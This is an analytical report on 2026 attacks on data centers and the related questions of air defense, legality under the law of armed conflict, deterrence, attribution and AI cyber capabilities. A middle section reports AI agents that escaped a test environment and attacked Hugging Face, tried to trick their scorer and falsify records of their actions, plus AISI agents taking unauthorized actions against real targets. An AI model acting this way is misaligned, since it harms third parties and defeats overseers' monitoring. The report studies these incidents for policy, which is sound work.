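After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran retaliated against neighboring countries that host US forces. On March 1 it hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones, which explode on impact, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security. Another drone came down close enough to a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, to damage it. Iran may have been aiming at that site or at something nearby. Its Revolutionary Guard Corps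 claimed responsibility for the strikes. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) dates the strikes to March 2.

Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. The strikes badly affected two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region. heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* reports 25 interrupted services and 34 impaired ones. Several UAE banks had trouble with their apps at the same time, but The National could not establish that the strikes were the cause (*Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026).

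In early March Amazon expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections, but it needed far longer. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Amazon said on September 15 that it could not recover customer data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

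Amazon began advising customers to move after the first Bahrain zone failed, and most had left before the second went down, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Customers who stayed could have lost their data even if they had copied it across zones, as providers recommend, because the damage reached several zones at once and only copies outside the region were safe.

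Iran also threatened sites it had not hit. On March 11 an outlet linked to the Guard Corps listed 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, including facilities of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI site that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

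### Kyiv and Yandex

Russia damaged a data center in Kyiv in July and began hitting such sites systematically in September. A drone attack on September 23 disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households in and around the city. One provider, Utels, lost power at a site that held its core equipment but restored service to most customers within about two hours (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). The hosting company MiroHost told reporters that an attack had destroyed the Kyiv data center it used, but 90% to 95% of its customers relied on equipment abroad and noticed nothing (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia's latest target*).

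Another company, Datagroup, said it kept all its services running from backup sites after a strike on September 25, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Cosmonova suffered damage the same day, and a second strike on September 26 shut down its data center and interrupted several television channels. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents an internet exchange point where Ukrainian networks connect, says that duplicate equipment limits the effect of such strikes but that many providers can't afford enough of it.

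Ukraine answered in October with strikes on Yandex, often described as Russia's Google. Drones hit its data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8, and FP-1 attack drones hit another at Kaluga on October 9. Ukraine also struck a third Yandex site, at Vladimir, and one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The outages affected banks, railway websites, state media and shops, according to UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*. Yandex arranged for other cloud providers to take on its customers' data and services, and could not say whether its own equipment could be repaired.

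| Attack | What the owner or provider reported | Claims that outsiders could not confirm | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | Direct hits on two sites; some data beyond recovery | Iran says the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work | General cloud |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Damage from a nearby strike, then loss of a second zone and of data | Iran makes the same claim | General cloud |
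| Kyiv sites | Damage and outages at several companies | Russia says two sites served Ukraine's Defense Ministry and security agencies | Internet, hosting and broadcasting |
| Yandex, Sasovo and Kaluga | Sasovo fully offline, Kaluga partly | The drones' maker says it completely disabled several modules at Kaluga | Cloud at both; AI training at Sasovo |
| Sberbank, Saratov region | No effect on operations | The extent of the damage | Under construction |

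The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, also reports damage to an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the Amazon strikes. Reuters did not mention that site when it reviewed the damage in September.

Only the Yandex strikes reached machines known to train AI, and no reported strike has hit a site that trains a frontier model. The Sasovo data center holds two of the three supercomputers Yandex used to develop its AI model, according to IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the attacks will probably have little effect on the worldwide AI race because Russia is years behind the leaders.

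### Outages without destroyed servers

A server that survives an attack cannot be used until it has electricity, cooling and a network connection, and until staff can safely reach it. At one of the UAE sites, firefighters cut both the main power supply and the generators while they fought the fire, so fuel for the generators would not have helped. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

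AI sites depend even more on this supporting equipment. A rack of AI chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to the Modern War Institute, compared with 5 to 15 for an ordinary rack. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat, so the machines have to slow down or switch off soon after the cooling stops. An attacker can therefore stop a site by hitting the substation, the pumps or the cables. Much of this equipment stands outdoors or beyond the fence, so the defended area has to extend beyond the buildings that hold the chips.

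The length of the outage depends on what breaks. Utels needed two hours to recover. An owner that lost its large transformers and had no spares might wait years for replacements, even if every chip still worked. Fire and water do more lasting damage because they can also reach the disks. Many OVHcloud customers permanently lost their data in the 2021 fire at its Strasbourg site because their backups were in the same building, according to DW.

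### Air defense over private property

Data center owners have spent heavily on keeping intruders out, but Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) finds the sites unprotected against drones and missiles. Air defense would add radar, interceptors and jammers that block a drone's radio link or satellite navigation. Jamming does little against a drone that can navigate without either.

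A single fire can close a site, so the defense has to stop nearly everything. Suppose it stops each drone with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Drones in the attack | Chance that at least one gets through if the defense stops 90% | Chance if it stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

Real defenses also run out of interceptors, so the later drones in a long attack have a better chance than the first ones.

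The cost of air defense is easier to justify at larger sites. If it cost $1 billion over the life of a site, a figure invented for illustration, it would pay for itself at the $30 billion Stargate UAE site if it lowered the chance of losing the site by a little over three percentage points. At an ordinary data center worth $500 million, the defense would cost twice as much as the site, so it could not pay for itself unless the public's losses also counted.

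Companies can't operate such a defense alone. CSIS points out that technology companies have security staff but no armies or air defenses. US law treats drones as aircraft, so a company that shot one down could be committing a federal crime, and private jamming is also illegal. Government agencies with specific authority can disable drones, and the armed forces are responsible for stopping missiles. A company could provide land, power and radar, and pay part of the cost. At Abilene, the arrangement would have to include Oracle, OpenAI, the site's operator Crusoe, and the companies that own the power equipment.

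Overseas, the host country would normally control its own airspace, perhaps with help from US forces based there. Reuters' sources say the UAE's plans for the AI campus include interceptors and jamming equipment, but they don't say who would operate them. A government with too few interceptors must also choose whether to protect air bases, cities or data centers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on September 25 that Ukraine would strengthen protection of its data centers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. Any air defenses Ukraine moves to them will leave other sites less protected.

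### Burying, spreading out and moving data centers

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers of Abu Dhabi. Six people told Reuters in September that officials were revising the project. The first phase would continue with some added protection, while the rest would probably be spread across several sites around the country. Officials were considering blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Reuters could not learn what this would cost or whether a final plan was close. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* presents the revision as a victory for Iran, which is an overstatement because construction is reportedly continuing.

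Rock and concrete protect chips well, and companies already run data centers in old mines and bunkers. But a buried site still needs power lines and cooling. One the size of the Abilene site would have to release hundreds of megawatts of heat through equipment that an enemy can see and hit. Burial is easier to justify for a small store of military data or backup weights than for a whole training cluster.

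Spreading a project equally over five sites limits the loss from an attack on any one of them to a fifth of the project's capacity. But each site needs its own air defense, so at the hypothetical price above, protecting all five would cost $5 billion instead of $1 billion. An owner could protect one large site well or accept weaker protection at each of several. Dispersal suits cloud services and finished models better than training runs.

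Spreading data centers across a few sites may not be enough to protect them. Yandex had four data centers in Russia and one in Finland, and Ukraine hit three of the four in Russia within days. Dispersal helps most when the attacker can't reach every site or when there are too many to hit.

The Modern War Institute expects most American and Chinese data centers to be inside their own countries' borders, where they have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Yandex's data centers were also inside their home country, Russia, but they were within range of Ukraine, which was already at war with Russia. US sites benefit from distance and from attackers' fear of retaliation.

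Sites in allied countries may offer cheap energy and be closer to their users, but companies can lose them in more ways than sites at home. The Modern War Institute suggests that in a regional war, China might press Malaysia to deny US companies access to data centers in Johor, or try to capture AI sites in southern Taiwan intact. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that an attacker trying to cut off an enemy's cloud computing might strike in neutral countries and widen the war.

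Governments and the owners of a few very large sites could probably afford to stop small drone attacks. Backup copies and spare capacity far away look like a better investment than more concrete against a major power that can keep firing missiles.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict recognizes only civilian objects, which no one may attack, and military objectives. It has no separate category for dual-use sites, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains. A data center becomes a military objective if, at the time of the attack, it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it offers the attacker a definite military advantage.

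Just Security explains how these tests apply. A site that processes intelligence for an army would meet the first, and an attack that hindered the army's operations would meet the second. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough, nor is having once trained a model that soldiers now use. The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that the answer could change if the site were still training that model for military work. An attacker in doubt has to presume the site is civilian.

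None of the justifications offered in 2026 clearly meets this standard. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role" of the data centers in supporting the enemy. According to Just Security, an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. UNIDIR found no public information showing whether the Amazon sites were contributing to military operations. Russia's claim about military traffic would matter if true, but Ukraine's foreign minister calls the sites civilian infrastructure.

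Zelensky described the Sasovo strike as a response to Russian attacks, but retaliation doesn't turn a civilian site into a military objective. In a Politico report summarized in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, the legal expert Kubo Mačák says that storing military intelligence or running military AI could make a data center a military objective, but hosting propaganda accounts could not. The Sasovo data center also stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that the UK has sanctioned over its role in Russia's defense sector. When The Kyiv Independent first reported the strike in *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, it was unclear which of the two Ukraine was aiming at.

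Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to reduce that harm, which might mean using a cyber operation to block the army's access to its data instead of bombing the building.

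Suppose a building holds 10,000 servers, of which 500 plan air strikes and the rest serve hospitals and banks. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military objective, so an attacker would not have to count damage to the other 9,500 servers as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count damage to any servers it could identify as purely civilian. On both views, the attacker must count patients who would foreseeably die because hospital systems failed, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that won't load.

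If an army can switch to backups elsewhere, destroying one data center gains the attacker less, so less civilian harm is enough to make the attack unlawful. Investing in backups can therefore strengthen a site's legal protection, although it doesn't stop the site from being a military objective.

### Separating military workloads

Governments that use commercial data centers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Just Security suggests keeping military work out of shared data centers, or at least in separate buildings. If neither is practical, governments could avoid sites that hold health or banking data.

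Some providers already separate part of their military work from civilian work. Microsoft reserves cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon, while Google says it serves the Pentagon through both its ordinary public cloud and isolated networks, according to The Intercept. Full separation would be expensive. Israel argues that commercial providers give it computing power and storage that state-owned data centers alone could not provide.

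Putting military and civilian computing in separate data centers protects civilians only if the attacker can tell the sites apart and cares about the difference. CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would respect the distinction. Separation also makes an attack on the military site easier to justify legally, since Kalpouzos considers a data center used mainly for military work a lawful target. Governments can keep the military site's location secret, but an enemy may then suspect every other site.

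An air defense battery is itself a military objective, so placing one beside a civilian data center puts a lawful target next to the servers it protects. The defender would do better to put the battery some distance away if it could still cover the site from there.

### Deterrence in the two wars

US military power did not deter Iran from attacking an American company's property. But the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so it had less to lose by retaliating than a country at peace would. CSIS wants the US government to declare that it will treat an attack on critical US companies' assets as an attack on the United States. Since the government had made no such commitment before March, Iran's strikes are weak evidence that one would fail to deter attacks.

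In the Russia-Ukraine war, the prospect of Ukrainian retaliation did not stop Russia from attacking data centers in September. It is uncertain whether Ukraine's strikes on Yandex will make Russia hold back. Those strikes came less than two weeks before October 16, when the Council on Foreign Relations described Ukraine's attacks as continuing.

Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine from attacking Russian data centers, which counts against assuming that a nuclear arsenal deters every attack on a country's AI infrastructure. But Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than four years, whereas Chinese or American leaders considering a first strike would be risking an existing peace.

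The revision of the UAE campus is the closest case to what MAIM would require, because officials were reacting to a threat against an AI project. Reuters reported that they looked for ways to spread out and protect the project without giving it up. This fits Abecassis's argument that attacks would slow development more than stop it. But the UAE was building a commercial service with foreign partners. A state that expected its survival to depend on superintelligence might accept much greater losses, or provoke much heavier attacks.

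These wars are a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China. Either country could use far more powerful weapons than the drones that hit Amazon and Yandex, so defenses that work in Kyiv or Abu Dhabi might fail. Each would also have stronger reasons to hold back, because a missile strike on the other could lead to nuclear war.

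## Whether the likely attackers can be identified and deterred

Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's data centers, but thieves and hackers rarely identify themselves. A threat of retaliation deters attackers only if the victim can identify them, they have something to lose, and they respond to threats. States that steal AI secrets, states that hide in infrastructure networks, criminals, and AI agents acting without human instruction differ in all three respects.

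### States that steal AI secrets

The best-proven case is that of a single engineer, Linwei Ding, who began copying Google's AI hardware designs and software in May 2022. Google noticed in December 2023, prosecutors charged him three months later, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The prosecutors had to prove their case in open court, so the public evidence is unusually strong. But the verdict came more than three and a half years after the first theft, by which time much of what he took was out of date.

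A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. The verdict therefore exposes Ding to prison but imposes no penalty on China. The case may deter other engineers who live in the United States, but an intelligence service can recruit someone else or use hackers who work from its own country.

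Distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training on its answers, is harder to prove. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and account data, but it did not publish the underlying records or show that the Chinese government was involved. Anthropic could close the accounts and tighten its checks, which would make further copying harder but would not punish the companies. They had little to lose because Anthropic didn't sell its services in China.

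Moonshot released a new model, Kimi K3, in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason the model is weaker at hacking than its US rivals. This hypothesis doesn't show whether the alleged copying continued after Anthropic's accusation.

The fall in Chinese commercial hacking after 2013 suggests that a state can respond to pressure when a president puts the whole relationship between the two countries at risk, which is a much greater threat than one prison sentence and some closed accounts.

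### States that hide in infrastructure networks

Microsoft and several Western governments named the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon in May 2023, when it had been active for roughly two years. The group broke into about 200 US infrastructure organizations, and US agencies later said it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies published technical clues that other companies could look for. They also argued that the group was probably preparing for sabotage, because targets such as water utilities were of little use to spies. China denied involvement, and the agencies did not publish evidence that would settle the matter, such as intercepted orders.

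The US responded mostly by disrupting the group's operations. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers under a court order. The hackers tried to rebuild the network. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese officials had hinted to US officials at a private meeting in December 2024 that the intrusions were connected to US support for Taiwan.

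If that report is right, better attribution might not have helped. A state that wants its rival to fear wartime blackouts gains something when the rival finds the intruders and guesses who sent them. The intruders also do no visible damage until a crisis, so a government that retaliates early has to justify harming a major trading partner over an attack that hasn't happened.

Sanctions have a poor record too. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over its role in Salt Typhoon, a campaign that spied on US telephone networks. By late 2026 Microsoft had found the group behind it using an AI hacking tool, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The sanctions did not stop the group, though they may have made its work harder.

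An AI developer may never see intruders who target its power supply. Hackers who wanted to cut the power to the Abilene data center could hide in a utility's network without touching a machine that belongs to OpenAI or Oracle. The utility would have to find them, and it would have much less money for the search than the companies that depend on it.

### Criminals

Criminals who demand money are often easier to identify. In May 2021 an extortion gang broke into the networks of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast, and the company shut down its pipeline. The FBI publicly named the gang, DarkSide, within three days. A month later the Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom. DarkSide said it was closing, but security researchers soon linked a new gang, BlackMatter, to the same people.

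Police pressure changes criminals' behavior, though often only for a while. Gangs need partners who trust them, servers, and a way to spend their money, and police can disrupt all three. Many gang leaders live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, so the threat of prison is weak while they stay there.

Criminals have also targeted AI services. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a network of people who had used stolen customer credentials to sell access to its AI models. After the company seized the network's website, members began to blame each other, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four of them, who were based in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The lawsuit shows that a company with enough data and legal resources can sometimes identify attackers by itself.

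A company can also decide not to report a breach. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their research. The company concluded that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and it did not inform the FBI. The public learned of the breach from The New York Times more than a year later. If OpenAI had misjudged the hacker, nobody outside the company could have corrected the mistake.

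### AI agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, some of the AI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

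The main part of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alarm on July 19, OpenAI examined its own systems. It found evidence against its agents on July 20 and took responsibility on July 21. OpenAI has admitted that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response.

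The public evidence about the incident is better than for most attacks by people. OpenAI published 37 pages on it, METR and Redwood published 91, and Hugging Face released its own technical account. METR and Redwood could read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts to study why agents joined in. Investigators almost never get such a record of a human hacker's thoughts. The most common motive was curiosity about how the automated scorer in their test worked, because the agents wanted to trick it. The agents' written reasoning isn't fully reliable, since they had also tried to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI also chose the period METR and Redwood examined, July 7 to 13, which leaves out the earlier activity that began in May.

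After the attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and strengthened the barriers between models under test and the internet. Changing the models' behavior seems harder. In September, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

AISI had a similar accident. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, across 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of tests and tighter limits on internet access, which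 allowed most work to resume around October 1.

| Case | Time from first known activity to public naming | Public proof | Main consequence | Behavior afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | 22 months | Court verdict | Conviction of one engineer | No clear evidence about China |
| Alleged distillation | Not published | Company's summary | Closed accounts | No clear evidence |
| Volt Typhoon | About 2 years | Technical clues and official judgments | Removal of software from routers | Hackers tried to rebuild |
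| DarkSide | 3 days after the shutdown | FBI statement | Loss of part of the ransom | Members apparently regrouped |
| OpenAI's agents | About 2 months (13 days from the start of the main attack) | Detailed reports from both companies and outside researchers | Expanded monitoring and isolation | Later model did worse in one simulation |

The evidence was strongest in the two cases where US law could reach the suspects. Prosecutors could search Ding's accounts, and OpenAI held the logs of its own agents. Identifying attackers quickly mattered less than having legal reach over them, since the FBI named DarkSide in days but couldn't arrest its leaders.

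### Whether anyone can deter an AI agent

Generous and colleagues doubt that threats would work on an AI system outside human control. They think sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect once the system had copied itself and obtained its own computing power and electricity. They recommend preparing response teams and equipment. They also want governments to be more careful about what they publish, because AI models learn from public descriptions of the methods used to catch them.

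Governments can threaten the people in charge of AI agents instead of the agents themselves. The agents in the July attack ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could switch them off. It has money, contracts and executives to lose. A lawsuit would not change an agent's motives, but it could make the next developer watch its agents more closely. OpenAI did not intend the attack, so a threat aimed only at deliberate attacks would have made no difference, and the threat has to cover negligence as well.

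Liability could also discourage companies from admitting what their agents have done. Suppose a developer that confesses must pay $500 million, while one that hides an attack pays $2 billion if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, hiding costs $400 million on average, so the developer is better off keeping quiet. A regulator could fix this by reducing the penalty for a prompt confession to less than $400 million, or by raising the chance of detection above 25%. Developers' cooperation matters because the Hugging Face case was solved using OpenAI's own alarm and logs.

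The reply works best while a known company runs the agents. It is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them privately. The developer can then no longer monitor or withdraw them, and the person running them may be anonymous. The reply would fail against a system that had copied itself to hijacked machines around the world. A court could still make the original developer pay, but that wouldn't stop the attack.

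Confusion over who is responsible could itself be dangerous. For several days in July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that a US company's software was behind the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, its government might have assumed that the United States had ordered the attack, and OpenAI could not truthfully have denied this until it had checked its logs.

### Measured abilities of AI attackers

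AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than most targets do. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research area. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate path for the attacker to find.

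In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had solved the cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

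The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test left out several things that would matter in a real attack:

| Condition in the test | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| Nobody responded to alarms | Easier for the model |
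| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Easier |
| AISI switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons | Easier |
| AISI disabled the models' safeguards against misuse | Easier than with the public versions |
| No cloud services, real users or neglected old machines | Could go either way |
| No human expert guided the models | Harder |

Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The result also doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity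 test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

The July attack supports AISI's view that a test can understate the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, failed Zero Energy on every attempt, yet it had helped break into a real company alongside a more capable research prototype and hundreds of other agents. A test of one model at a time does not measure what that model can do in such a group.

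The runs ended with administrative control, so they don't show that a model could steal another model's weights from an AI developer. A thief would still have to get the weights past any limits on outgoing data.

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two leading models exceeded that trend. These estimates rest on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or longer, so the exact rate is uncertain.

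### How quickly the abilities spread

Developers of closed models can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but these controls don't work once anyone can download the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

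One example is The Last Ones, an easier AISI range that simulates a weakly defended company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break through it. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, was the first to complete the range, in April 2026. Kimi K3 completed it in July, before its weights were publicly released. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested it with AISI. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

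Open models are also often cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its ranges cost about $85 with two older closed models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got much less far. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open models may match the Zero Energy result in 2027. If they do, many people whom no government is watching will be able to carry out such attacks.

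### What cheaper attacks do to threats and defenses

When attacks become easier to launch, deterrence by punishment weakens first, because investigations still take time. Suppose a government can trace 50 intrusions a year. If there are 100 intrusions, it can retaliate for half of them. If there are 1,000, it can retaliate for only 5%, and the punishment has to be ten times as heavy to deter attackers equally well.

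Shared tools also make attackers harder to trace. In November 2026 the European Commission confirmed an AI-driven campaign that it had first detected on October 22. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program that runs attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has linked ARTEX to both Salt Typhoon and North Korean hackers, so finding it on a network does little to identify who used it. Canada discovered a breach of its export permit system on November 25, and attackers also used AI tools to help disrupt the UK's welfare and pensions department. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada did not identify its attackers or link them to the other two cases.

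Defenses also deter less when attacks are cheaper. An attacker who values success at $1 million and pays $50,000 per attempt needs at least a 5% chance of success to break even. At $168 per attempt, the attacker needs a chance of only about one in 6,000, although the $168 covers only running the model, not gaining access or hiding afterwards. Few companies can defend themselves well enough to deter such an attacker.

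A defense can protect a company even if it deters no one. If the company blocks 999 of 1,000 attempts, it has avoided 999 break-ins, even though the attacker will keep trying. A threat of punishment prevents nothing unless it deters the attacker. Cheaper attacks therefore favor denial over punishment, provided that companies judge their defenses by how many attacks they stop rather than how many attackers they deter. The company must also be able to survive the attempt that succeeds, which it may not if the target is model weights.

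The threat of punishment can still help deter attackers who can be identified and have a lot to lose. A state that caused a long blackout would have trouble blaming it on an anonymous hobbyist, and a developer can pay for the damage its agents do.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses that need fixing. In two weeks, AISI's staff used several frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform and fixed several real faults. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that success in a UK government pilot with similar aims depended less on the choice of model than on using it within an orderly process in which human experts checked the findings and decided what to repair first. In July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's agents.

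Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code and network plans, which an attacker has to discover, and they can test software before releasing it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI that writes more secure code fifth in importance. Defenders with access to the best closed models also have several months before open models catch up.

Defenders lose the advantage of a four-to-seven-month head start if they can't make repairs in time. The NCSC now tells organizations to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. A cloud provider can update thousands of servers overnight, but the company that runs a data center's cooling may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown to update the controllers. If that shutdown is a year away, the head start is too short.

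## Where the doctrines conflict with one another

A government can combine several of these doctrines, as the United States does in its cyber strategy of March 2026. But some measures work against each other at the same site. Stronger protection may alarm a rival, spare copies of a model give thieves more places to steal it from, and inspections that reassure outsiders also show them where a site is weak.

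### Whether hardening calms or provokes a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise states not to fortify their largest data centers. They want understandings about data centers similar to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses to preserve the balance that discouraged a first strike. They warn that even rumors of fortification could make a rival fear a bid for dominance. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller disagree, arguing that an AI sector able to survive an attack gives a rival less reason to launch one. Mazarr agrees with them and would hide, disperse and actively defend AI sites.

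Both sides can cite Cold War precedents on protection. A missile defense that could block retaliation looked threatening, while hidden submarines made each superpower more confident that it could wait in a crisis. A fortified data center could resemble either one. Protecting it looks like missile defense if it is training a system that might overpower the rival, but if it keeps hospitals and supply chains running, its survival mainly gives its government time to think, as the submarines did.

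These invented numbers show when a strike would benefit a rival. Suppose the rival sees a 40% chance of losing 100 if it does nothing, an average loss of 40. If it strikes, it loses 20, including losses from any retaliation, but a successful strike prevents the loss of 100. With an 80% chance of success, the strike reduces the average loss by 32, leaving the rival 12 better off than if it did nothing. If hardening cuts the chance of success to 30%, the reduction is only 12, and the strike leaves the rival 8 worse off.

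| Rival's estimated chance of losing 100 | Gain from striking if success is 80% likely | If 50% likely | If 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +12 | 0 | −8 |
| 20% | −4 | −10 | −14 |

Frelinger and Mueller's argument therefore holds for a site that is already hard to destroy. The period before hardening is complete is dangerous because the rival knows that a later strike will be less effective. Suppose it will learn within a year whether its fear is justified, and the loss cannot happen before then. If the site stays vulnerable, the rival can wait and strike only if the danger is real. That plan is worth 0.4 × (80 − 20), or 24, compared with 12 for striking now. If hardening will be complete by then, waiting is worth only 0.4 × (30 − 20), or 4, so striking now is better.

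This supports the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy*, at least for slow and visible construction. If the chance of a successful strike fell steadily from 80% to 30% over five years, an immediate strike would be worthwhile during the first three years. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground data centers take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and note that a rival could sabotage the work at any point.

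A government can shorten the dangerous period or make it less dangerous. If the rival's fear falls to 20%, it would lose 4 even by striking immediately, so the government should reassure the rival before building. A credible threat of retaliation also helps. If it raised the cost of a strike from 20 to 35, the rival would lose 3 by attacking the unprotected site.

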